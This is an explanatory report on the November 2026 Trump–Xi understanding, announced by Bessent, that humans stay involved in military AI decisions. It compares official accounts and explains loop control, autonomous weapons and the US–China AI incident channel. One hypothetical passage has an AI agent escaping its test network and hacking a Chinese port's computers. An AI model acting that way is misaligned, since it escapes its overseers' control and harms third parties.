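# The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026)

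## The Shenzhen meeting and the basic ideas behind it

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives his remarks, which are the source for the military commitment. This report calls what he described "the Shenzhen understanding", a name that implies nothing about its legal status.

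### The run of meetings

The two leaders talked for about an hour on the sidelines of the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) and their fourth since Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The first of the four took place in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and focused mainly on trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the resulting deal lists Chinese promises to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, lift export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and end retaliation against American chipmakers.

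In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. Xi proposed there that the two countries build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, "strategic stability" means that neither side gains by striking first. Xi used it more broadly, to cover the whole relationship, including trade. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, was the first defence secretary to accompany a president to China. Hegseth spoke with the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, at the state banquet, though the two do not seem to have held a separate meeting. In its readout (a government's own published summary of a meeting), China called for better use of the channels between the two countries, including military ones.

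Xi paid the return visit in September, his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. This time the results included AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to open a line for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated on the incident line in the talks preparing for the summit. That may help explain why a finance minister announced the Shenzhen understanding, a commitment about the conduct of war.

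The Shenzhen meeting produced little on trade. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Decisions on the tariff cuts under negotiation and on the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, have been left until then. The Miami summit is also the next occasion on which the leaders could put the military commitment in writing.

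### What "SI" means

Bessent used the term "SI" instead of "AI" when he spoke to CNBC. It stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence in general.

The name "super intelligence" was two months old. In September, Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose "superior", "extreme" or "supreme" intelligence to replace "artificial intelligence", which he wrote that many people thought inaccurate. A few days later, on 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that US government documents, and "hopefully the world's", would from then on say "super" instead of "artificial" (Reuters, *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). He said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026).

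Xi arrived in Washington that same week. After the summit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The new talks are therefore called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that replaced the old term across the US government, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "era of super intelligence".

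The word is not widely used outside the US government. Borenstein (2026) observed in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the leaders who spoke after Trump at the UN kept saying "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting also used "artificial intelligence", eight weeks after the White House said that Xi had agreed to the change.

The administration's new name, "SI", covers software already in use, such as a program that picks out tanks in drone video, so the promise the two leaders made in Shenzhen covers such software too. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything, which does not yet exist or is only now coming into view. Someone who takes Bessent's "SI" in that sense will wrongly conclude that the promise applies only to future machines.

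It is less clear how simple a system can be and still count as "SI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order changed the name but left existing legal definitions as they were, at least for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Counted from the signing, that period ended on 28 November, eight days after Bessent's interview. For decades, some weapons have fired automatically by following fixed rules written by engineers, without any machine learning. Whether such a weapon contains any "SI" depends on the term's definition, which the promise did not include.

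### Three military uses of AI

Armed forces use AI for many tasks that hardly anyone wants to restrict, such as scheduling repairs and translating intercepted messages. The debate about human involvement concerns three applications closely tied to the use of force.

The most widespread is decision support, in which software analyses data and proposes targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. Suppose an army is looking for mobile missile launchers. Software searches thousands of satellite photographs overnight and flags forty vehicles that resemble launchers, ranked by its confidence in each match. In the morning an officer chooses which ones to strike. The software fires nothing, but it determines which forty vehicles the officer looks at and which several thousand the officer never sees. If it has mistaken a fuel lorry for a launcher, the only safeguard is the officer's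 attention to that entry on the list.

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a small aircraft with a warhead in its nose, which a crew launches towards a stretch of enemy coast. It circles there for an hour or two, and when its sensors detect the signal of an air-defence radar, it dives on the source. The crew chose the area, the time and the kind of target, but not this particular radar, which they may not have known was there when they launched the aircraft. Weapons of this kind are the "killer robots" that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said must have no place in the future. Less than an hour after his speech, Trump renamed the technology from the same podium.

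AI could also be used in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. An early-warning centre receives heat readings from satellites and tracks from radars. A program could combine them and report, for example, that a flash over the ocean is 90 per cent likely to be a missile launch and that the missile will land in eighteen minutes. Another program could set out the possible responses for the president, and a third could send the launch order itself. Only the third takes the decision away from people, but the others influence it, because a leader with a few minutes to act will know little beyond what the warning system reports. When Xi met Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, in 2024, the two said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers military decisions in general, including those involving the officer with the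 list and the aircraft over the coast.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe how much of a decision remains with a person in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, identifies it, decides what to do and acts. A person can be in the loop, on it or out of it. An air-defence battery is a good example because the same equipment can work in all three ways.

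The battery has a radar, a computer and a set of launchers, and it guards an airfield. Its radar detects a cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying low at 900 kilometres an hour. The missile covers 15 kilometres a minute, so the crew have two minutes to respond.

With a person in the loop, the computer identifies the object as a hostile missile, recommends an interceptor and waits for an operator to approve that particular shot. If the operator suspects that the object is an airliner with a broken transponder, the operator can prevent the launch by doing nothing.

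With a person on the loop, the computer automatically fires at anything that meets the conditions the crew have set, such as approaching the airfield above a certain speed without sending a friendly signal. The operator watches the screen and can press a button to stop it. If the operator is too tired, distracted or unsure to act, the battery will shoot down the airliner, which would have been spared under the first arrangement.

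When people are out of the loop, nobody can affect what happens to the object once the radar has picked it up. The crew might have switched the battery to automatic and taken shelter, or jamming might have cut the link between the launchers and the control cabin. Somebody still set the conditions and switched the system on beforehand.

The boundaries between these arrangements depend on how much time the operator has as much as on how the system is designed. If twenty missiles arrive together instead of one, an operator who must approve every shot has six seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to question what the screen shows. If the operator is on the loop and the computer fires half a second after it identifies a target, no one can press the stop button in time, so the operator is effectively out of the loop. For this reason, crews may run the same battery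 differently on a quiet day and under heavy attack.

The three terms specify when a person can intervene, but not whether that person has the information, time and standing to do it well. "Human involvement" and "human control", two other expressions in this debate, differ on this point. "Human involvement", the idea in Bessent's account, covers any part that a person plays in a decision. On a generous reading, it includes even the crew who switched the battery on and walked away. "Human control", the term Xi uses, requires a person to have real power to understand, direct and stop what the system does.

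### Why two rivals might both want a person there

The United States and China are each preparing for a possible war with the other, and a machine that decides faster than the enemy looks like an advantage. Both still have reasons to want a person involved, even if that slows the decision.

One risk is an accident. Software trained on examples can fail when it encounters something the examples did not include, such as a new kind of civilian drone or a ship with unusual lights. Every weapon that runs the same program has the same faults, so all of them may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a person's mistake happens once, at one post. The weapons could hit the other side's forces, a neutral airliner or their own side's troops.

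False alarms are more dangerous, because a government that responds at once to a false report of an attack starts a war. A person can consider questions that the warning system's data doesn't cover, such as whether a political crisis would explain an attack or why an enemy would begin with a single missile. This is an argument for having someone who can doubt the system, but it is weaker if people tend to accept whatever the system reports, as studies of human oversight suggest they often do.

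Speed is a separate danger, even when every system works as intended. If a Chinese patrol drone strayed towards an American destroyer, the ship's automatic defences might shoot it down. A Chinese coastal battery, also on automatic, might then detect the missile launch close to Chinese forces and fire at the ship. Aircraft on both sides would receive new target lists. All of this could happen before anyone could wake either president, and without either government choosing to fight. Requiring a person to approve the next step would slow the sequence and give Trump or Xi a chance to pick up the telephone.

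In all three cases each country is exposed to the other's machines as well as its own, so each gains when the other keeps people involved in decisions. Agreement is still difficult because the side that waits for human approval may lose the ship, and it would be better off still if only its opponent waited. How much this matters depends on the decision. A country whose nuclear submarines can survive a first strike loses little by taking another ten minutes before it retaliates, but an air-defence crew may be killed if it takes another ten seconds. The common interest is therefore strongest for the largest decisions and weakest for the smallest and fastest. Bessent's account follows a similar pattern, since he spoke of human involvement in any military decision but ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions.

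## What Bessent, Trump and Beijing each said was agreed

Within about a day and a half of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese government published its readout, Trump talked about AI to NBC and again at the White House, and Bessent gave an interview to CNBC. All three described the same conversation of about an hour, but they differed widely on how much it achieved. Beijing reported that Xi made a general call for human control of AI. Trump mentioned guardrails but did not define them. The rule about military decisions comes from Bessent's account.

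### The Chinese readout

Beijing published its account first. The leaders met on the afternoon of 19 November, and Xinhua's Chinese text was online by 4.20 p.m. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026) puts AI at the end of Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. The official English version is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026); Chinese embassies routinely repost such texts from Beijing. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent the "security risks" of AI and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

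The Chinese word for those risks, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". The official translators chose "security risks", which suggests hostile use, while Xinhua's English story has "safety risks", which suggests accidents. Xi's sentence is about AI in general, and none of these versions mentions armed forces, weapons or war in connection with it, though either reading could cover a rule about weapons.

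The call for human control appears in Xi's part of the Chinese readout. Readouts of this kind separate what each leader said from what both accepted. This one gives Xi's remarks, then Trump's, and then a short paragraph on what "the two sides" agreed, which was to draw up an action plan for the relationship and carry out the presidents' "consensus". Trump's only reported remark on AI is that the two countries should cooperate more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The readout does not record him accepting Xi's point. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also notes that the ministry reported no specific safety mechanism. The "consensus" could still include human control, since the readout does not list what the presidents agreed under that term.

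Xi's sentence was not new either. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese account of the White House talks on 24 September, already reported him asking for people to keep control of the technology, so the sentence could have appeared in the November text whether or not the leaders had settled anything that afternoon. The September account used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in both leaders' remarks, but the November account used Trump's own term, "super intelligence", in his remarks and kept the ordinary term in Xi's.

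Most foreign readers will have seen less than this, because Xinhua's English story includes Xi's sentence on human control but omits Trump's remark about super intelligence. China Military, the English-language news site of the Chinese armed forces, ran the Xinhua report that evening.

### Trump's guardrails

Trump spoke to NBC on the day of the meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said of SI that "we agreed that we both have a strong interest" and added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." In AI, a guardrail is any measure meant to keep the technology from doing harm, such as a law, a safety test, a chatbot filter or an order to soldiers.

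BigGo is a financial news site summarising someone else's interview. It converts dollar figures into yen, so it may have worked from a Japanese report. If so, Trump's words were translated from English into Japanese and back. The gist of its summary is therefore more reliable than the exact wording.

By Trump's own account, the two leaders "agreed" only that they are both interested. He says "we think" guardrails would be good to have, which is a shared opinion rather than a decision. In its headline, BigGo describes this as an agreement on guardrails.

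Trump added that "we didn't get into the definition", but it is unclear which one he meant. BigGo's article gives the undefined word as "minimum" in the body but as "superintelligence" in the summary at the top. If the leaders never discussed what "minimum" meant, they are unlikely to have settled on a rule as exact as the one Bessent gave. If they only skipped the definition of superintelligence, they could still have agreed that people must take part in military decisions and left open which software counts.

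On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted, EconoTimes reports, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his speech with Xi's call for human control. The speech does not contradict Bessent, because a promise between two governments about their own armed forces would not be global and would put no limits on AI companies. But it does suggest that Trump cared about the word "minimum" in the phrase more than the rest.

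Trump also gave Fox News an interview from Shenzhen, but it is probably no guide to the outcome. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release promoting the interview, has "Super Intelligence" in its title, is dated 19 November and describes the broadcast as "last night". If that means the night of the 18th in Washington, it was already the morning of the 19th in Shenzhen, and Trump was speaking some hours before he met Xi.

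Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, reported for the US public radio network NPR that Trump did not formally take questions while he was in China, although presidents usually do so on foreign trips. Reporters had to wait for his White House news conference on 20 November. *What Trump addressed during his lengthy White House news conference* (PBS News, 2026) describes him promoting his Asia trip and defending his relationships with Xi and with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, who had joined the two leaders for three-way talks in Shenzhen. This time Trump called the AI result "joint guardrails". "Joint" makes the guardrails a shared undertaking, which is more than he had claimed on NBC, but the phrase does not specify what they would be.

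### Bessent on CNBC

Bessent's interview took place on the same Friday, after he had returned from Shenzhen. He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne, and he put its content in three ways:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
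- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three wordings describe different rules. "Any military decisions" covers small decisions as well as large ones, while the other two apply only to major actions or operations. The wording about launching an operation also doesn't cover what happens once it is under way. Negotiators with an agreed sentence in front of them would normally repeat it, but Bessent was talking live on television, and people who know a text well still paraphrase it.

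Reuters reported in its opening sentence that the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions that "use" AI, whereas Bessent had spoken of decisions that SI "makes". An officer who picks targets from a computer's list is using AI, but it would be odd to say that the AI made the decision. The story also mentions "other safeguards" besides human involvement, but doesn't quote Bessent on what they were. He may have meant only the limit on autonomy.

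The last of the three wordings came in answer to doubts that two countries racing each other in AI would keep such a promise. Bessent had just argued that American laboratories must stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models, but he said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He seems to mean that the race is about who builds the best systems, while the agreement is about who gives the order to use force, so a country could try to win the race and still keep a person in charge of its weapons. This is coherent, but it assumes that leaving people out of decisions brings no military advantage, or that neither side would take the advantage if it did.

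### Where the accounts overlap

The table compares the Chinese readout with what Trump and Bessent said in their television interviews. Trump's phrase "joint guardrails", which he used at the White House, would go beside his remarks to NBC.

| Element | Chinese readout, 19 November | Trump to NBC, 19 November | Bessent on CNBC, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders talked about AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
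| AI needs some kind of limit | Yes, in Xi's words | Yes, "minimum guardrails" | Yes |
| People must keep a role | Yes, "always under human control" | Not in the quoted words | Yes, "always be involved" |
| Both leaders accepted this | Not stated | Yes, for guardrails in general | Yes |
| The limit applies to military decisions | No | Not in the quoted words | Yes |
| No autonomy in major military actions | No | Not in the quoted words | Yes |

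According to both the Chinese and American sides, AI came up and someone in the room wanted limits on it. Both governments also describe a role for people. Xi refers to "human control" and Bessent to people being "involved", and both use the word "always". But control is a much stronger requirement than involvement, and the Chinese text presents it as what Xi wants, whereas Bessent presents involvement as what both leaders agreed. Of the three accounts in the table, only Bessent's includes the application to armed forces and the ban on autonomy in major actions.

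Nothing in Beijing's readout conflicts with what Bessent said, so its omission does not amount to a denial. A government that wants human control over all AI would also have little reason to object to it in war. All of these statements come from the first two days, and a later confirmation or denial by the Pentagon or a Chinese ministry would be stronger evidence than any comparison of their wording.

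### Why the Treasury Secretary speaks for this

A promise about how armed forces behave would normally come from a president or a defence minister. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke about this one because the two governments have handled AI largely through their trade negotiators.

That arrangement was visible months earlier. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written in May around Trump's visit to Beijing, predicted that the AI dialogue would lean towards trade matters and make progress through export controls and the governance of AI models. Before the September summit, Bessent worked on the line for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's text lists He Lifeng, the vice-premier who has negotiated with Bessent in the trade talks, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, among the Chinese officials present in Shenzhen. It names no defence official, although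 the list ends with "and others".

Bessent knows the issue and the Chinese negotiators, so he is well placed to report what the leaders said about AI, but less so to explain what it means for a missile crew. Soldiers and lawyers have long used terms such as "autonomous" and "major military action" in technical senses, and there is no particular reason to think that a finance minister speaking on a business channel was doing the same.

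### A point the others left out, or a sharper summary?

Bessent may have reported something real that the other accounts left out, since readouts often omit subjects that were discussed. BigGo Finance reports that Trump said after the meeting that the two countries shared an interest in keeping energy moving through the Strait of Hormuz and in denying Iran nuclear weapons. The Chinese text covers this only with a line about "regional and international issues of mutual interest". A similarly general phrase could also cover a sentence about autonomous weapons.

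The speed of publication supports the same conclusion. The text was online by 4.20 p.m., after an afternoon meeting of about an hour, so it was probably largely written beforehand and based mainly on Xi's prepared remarks. Something the two men settled in conversation could easily have come too late to be included.

Bessent also seems to have known what was and was not discussed. He told CNBC that the spying allegations involving a former head of the chipmaker Nvidia had not come up between the leaders. On trade, where a Treasury Secretary would have most to gain from exaggerating, AsiaOne's text shows that he claimed only a "robust discussion" and offered no specific results. His phrasing also hints at a written document. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition "when it says that both sides agree" on a human role. People tend to use "it says" about something written down,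 but he was on live television and may equally have misspoken, so the phrase is weak evidence.

Officials could have prepared such a document. In early October, Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that the two sides had agreed to hold the next round of the AI dialogue in November (*世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026). If the two teams met before the summit, they may have brought their leaders a sentence to approve.

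This explanation is doubtful because Beijing had good reasons to publish the rule if it existed. The rule would have shown an American president accepting, for the most dangerous uses of AI, what Xi had been asking for in general. Chinese state media also do cover military AI. In the same October report, CCTV retold an American news story about US forces who had prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report was wrong about its cargo. It also summarized the pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, mentioning both nuclear weapons and a prudent and responsible approach to military AI. A broader promise from Trump would therefore probably have received at least a brief mention in the Chinese account.

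Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that day, which gave them a chance to put a military commitment in writing. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but, according to EconoTimes, contained no new arms-control agreement. A ban on autonomous AI in major military actions would arguably be such an agreement, which suggests the declaration left it out. Trump and Xi may have wanted to keep their bilateral understanding out of a text that included Russia.

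Alternatively, Bessent's summary may have been more precise than the conversation itself. That need not involve dishonesty, since reports of meetings often gain precision as they pass from one person to the next. It happened elsewhere in this story, when a headline writer turned Trump's "we think it's good" into an agreement. American officials have also overstated what China accepts before. Xi was still saying "artificial intelligence" in Shenzhen, although the White House had claimed that he had agreed to the new name. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post from a Bloomberg report. Later that day, Xi called for human control at the White House. Trump may have meant only that neither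 side wanted new regulation, so the example is weak, but it gives some reason for caution about treating an American account of China's position as China's own.

Ordoñez's NPR story on the trip ran under a headline that described Trump as offering "little results", and the decisions on tariffs had slipped to December. An official asked on television to name the achievements of such a trip has an incentive to make a general exchange about AI sound like a rule.

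One conversation could have produced all of these accounts. Xi might have read out his line that AI must always stay under human control, and Trump might have replied that he agreed and that nobody wants a computer starting a war. The Chinese note-taker, with Xi's sentence already in the draft, would have seen no need to add Trump's reply. Trump would have remembered that they both wanted some guardrails and that nobody went into detail. Bessent would have remembered that the two presidents agreed about war, and the next day he would have described it in the vocabulary he had picked up from months of AI talks. Each account would be honest, but the leaders would have agreed only on the principle, and Bessent would have added the words "any", "major" and "autonomous".

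This middle version fits the evidence somewhat better than a negotiated rule that Beijing chose not to mention. It explains why Bessent's wording shifts from one sentence to the next, why Trump was vague on the day itself, and why the Chinese text contains the general idea without the military one. But it is far from certain. If officials had drafted a single agreed sentence in advance and Beijing had held it back for the coming action plan, the public statements would look much the same. Under either version, Bessent's exact words are a poor guide to what China thinks it accepted. If Beijing does put the understanding in its own words, the main question will be whether it adds "military" to Xi's general phrase "human control".

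## What Xi and Trump each wanted from talks on AI

For months before Shenzhen, Xi had been calling for AI to stay under human control. Over the same months, Trump had rejected any international regulation of AI but was willing to discuss its dangers with China. Neither had made a rule about military decisions a main public demand, but such a rule could suit both.

### Xi's call for human control

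At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Xi pushed for a global body to govern AI. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that these were his first comments on a plan Beijing had unveiled earlier that year, and that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. In July 2026, Xi announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xiong (2026) called "a public good for improving global AI governance" in the Xinhua article *Riding the wave of innovation*.

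He made the announcement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said that the development and governance of AI should be a global effort (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). According to the text of his speech in the Oman Observer, he wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That was almost certainly aimed at US export controls on advanced chips, so Xi was asking for fewer American restrictions as well as safer AI.

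It is unclear what Xi means by "control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, one contributor notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but that its meaning varies widely, from political control to cybersecurity, for instance. A government that licenses AI companies and monitors their products controls AI in the political sense, even if its navy lets a missile battery fire automatically. Xi's phrase could therefore be used to support a rule about weapons, but it does not imply one.

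Xi used the phrase at the White House on 24 September, when he said publicly that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). In the closed talks, according to the Chinese readout quoted in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), he suggested that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". This was a much smaller request than a global organization, because two governments can talk and do some joint work against misuse without a treaty or a secretariat.

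In the two days before he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi talked about AI mostly as a source of growth. He told business leaders on 18 November that APEC members should deepen their cooperation on AI, and he presented China as a vast testing ground for driverless cars and drone delivery (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day he called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged its "broad application" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). That speech's passage on AI does not mention human control, which he raised with Trump a few hours later. Together, the speeches and the talks show that he wants AI to spread quickly and sees human control as a condition on that spread rather than a reason to slow it. The omission does not show that he had lost interest in safety, since growth is a natural topic at an economic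 forum.

In the passages where Xi called for human control in July and September, he did not mention weapons or armed forces. "Misuse and abuse" could include reckless military use, but it more readily suggests fraud, hacking and terrorism. Xi most clearly applied the principle to war in his 2024 pledge with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

### Trump's objection to regulation

Trump addressed the APEC leaders on 19 November, hours before he met Xi. He said of SI that "it's almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that these needed very careful management. He then said that the United States opposed regulation and "anything to control and stifle SI". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) takes these quotations from White House pool reports, which one journalist writes on behalf of the rest.

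Reporters disagree on which kind of AI regulation Trump opposed. The pool reports say "robust" regulation, while the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı uses *küreselci*, "globalist", in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). One of these is presumably a mishearing. If he said "globalist", he was objecting to rules from international bodies and left room for national rules or a deal between two countries. If he said "robust", he was objecting to any strong rule, whoever writes it. "Robust" fits the "minimum guardrails" he mentioned to NBC later that day, while "globalist" is closer to how his officials usually talk.

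Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had used that vocabulary after the September summit. He wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios's position allows two governments to warn each other, compare methods and even make promises, but it does not allow an outside body to tell American companies or agencies what to do. It therefore rules out Xi's new organization but permits most of what he proposed in September.

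Trump has been less consistent about guardrails. After the May summit he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on them. By September he was calling fears about AI a hoax, and on the morning of Xi's visit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He seems to have meant that prosecutors can punish misuse under existing law and that AI needs no rules of its own. In November he again favoured guardrails, as long as they were minimal. He opposed international control throughout these months, so that opposition is a better guide to what he would accept than any single remark about guardrails.

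### The May and September agreements

The two governments had tried to hold regular talks on AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start again. China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that they would "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", but neither side published an agenda.

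During that visit in May, Bessent told CNBC he wanted a "protocol" of best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", by which he meant groups such as terrorists and criminals. The Shenzhen understanding, which he announced in November, instead restricts what the two governments themselves do with powerful AI.

Chinese and American teams discussed AI again during trade consultations on the weekend before the September summit. The Chinese side called the exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), wording that diplomats usually use for polite disagreement. The summit then produced the SI Dialogue, the channel for reporting AI incidents and the promise of faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but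 thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The two governments announced the AI items in nearly the same words, apart from the name of the technology and the date. The White House promised a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The similarity suggests that officials had agreed on the text line by line before either side published it. The two governments issued these statements within a day of each other in September, but they issued no matching statements on the military rule in November, which is some evidence that the rule had not reached the same stage.

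### How the incident channel is meant to work

The channel is meant to let each government warn the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with its AI. During the talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent has since said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz reports that some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the popular name for the link between Washington and Moscow.

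Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such a misunderstanding could arise if an American company's AI agent escaped from its closed test network and started breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers would see a skilled attack from American servers, and Beijing would have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. Washington could prevent retaliation by explaining within the hour which system was responsible and how to block it.

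Either government would have reasons not to send a warning. Washington, for example, would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its product and telling a rival something about what the product can do. The company would also have to report the problem to its own government first. Both governments will therefore be tempted to wait and see whether the other notices. Clear rules about when to send an alert would make waiting harder.

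No such rules are public. The White House did not define an "incident" in September, and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments sometimes keep such details secret, so the two sides may have settled more than they have published.

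It is also unclear whether the channel covers military AI. If a Chinese naval drone fired on an American ship because its software had misread a radar signal, that would be a serious incident involving a Chinese model. But the officers concerned would want to speak first to other officers, not to the Treasury Department. The military crisis communications, which the September announcements listed separately, look more suitable. But the governments promised only to speed up work on those, so such an incident could happen before they were ready.

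### Whether the dialogue met in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, two days before the leaders met. No public report of a separate session seems to have followed by the end of the month. The deadline may have passed without a meeting, officials may have met quietly around the summit, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised Bessent's plan as "a new Shenzhen dialogue", which would fit a session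 held at or around the summit. Diplomatic dates often slip, so a missed one would matter less for the idea of talks than for the military rule, whose terms specialists could have worked out in the dialogue.

Bessent's phrase about human judgment is the closest known precursor to the improvised answer he gave CNBC ten days later. He used it in prepared remarks, which shows that a human role was on the American agenda before the trip. But the November speech was about AI in general, and Bessent expected the two sides to compare practices, not to accept a rule. Officials may have developed the phrase into a sentence for their leaders, or Bessent may have gone to Shenzhen with the idea in mind and interpreted the conversation that way.

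### The motives analysts see

Beijing became more interested in AI safety talks after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of users in spring 2026. Chinese officials at first treated the model as hype or as a pretext for shutting China out, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them. Lee says this gives China "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also thinks Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably write rules and speed up deployment at the same time.

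Bessent's explanation is less flattering to China. He thinks it wants guardrails because it is behind, and said in May that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Fudan's analysts answer that the American lead is small. In March 2026 the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a widely used ranking. But Arena measures how well chatbots perform, and a country can be close on such a ranking and still lack the one model that finds security flaws in its telephone network. Lee's account is more convincing than Bessent's because it explains why Chinese attitudes shifted when they did. It cannot fully explain China's interest, though, since Xi was promoting a global AI body in 2025, before Mythos appeared.

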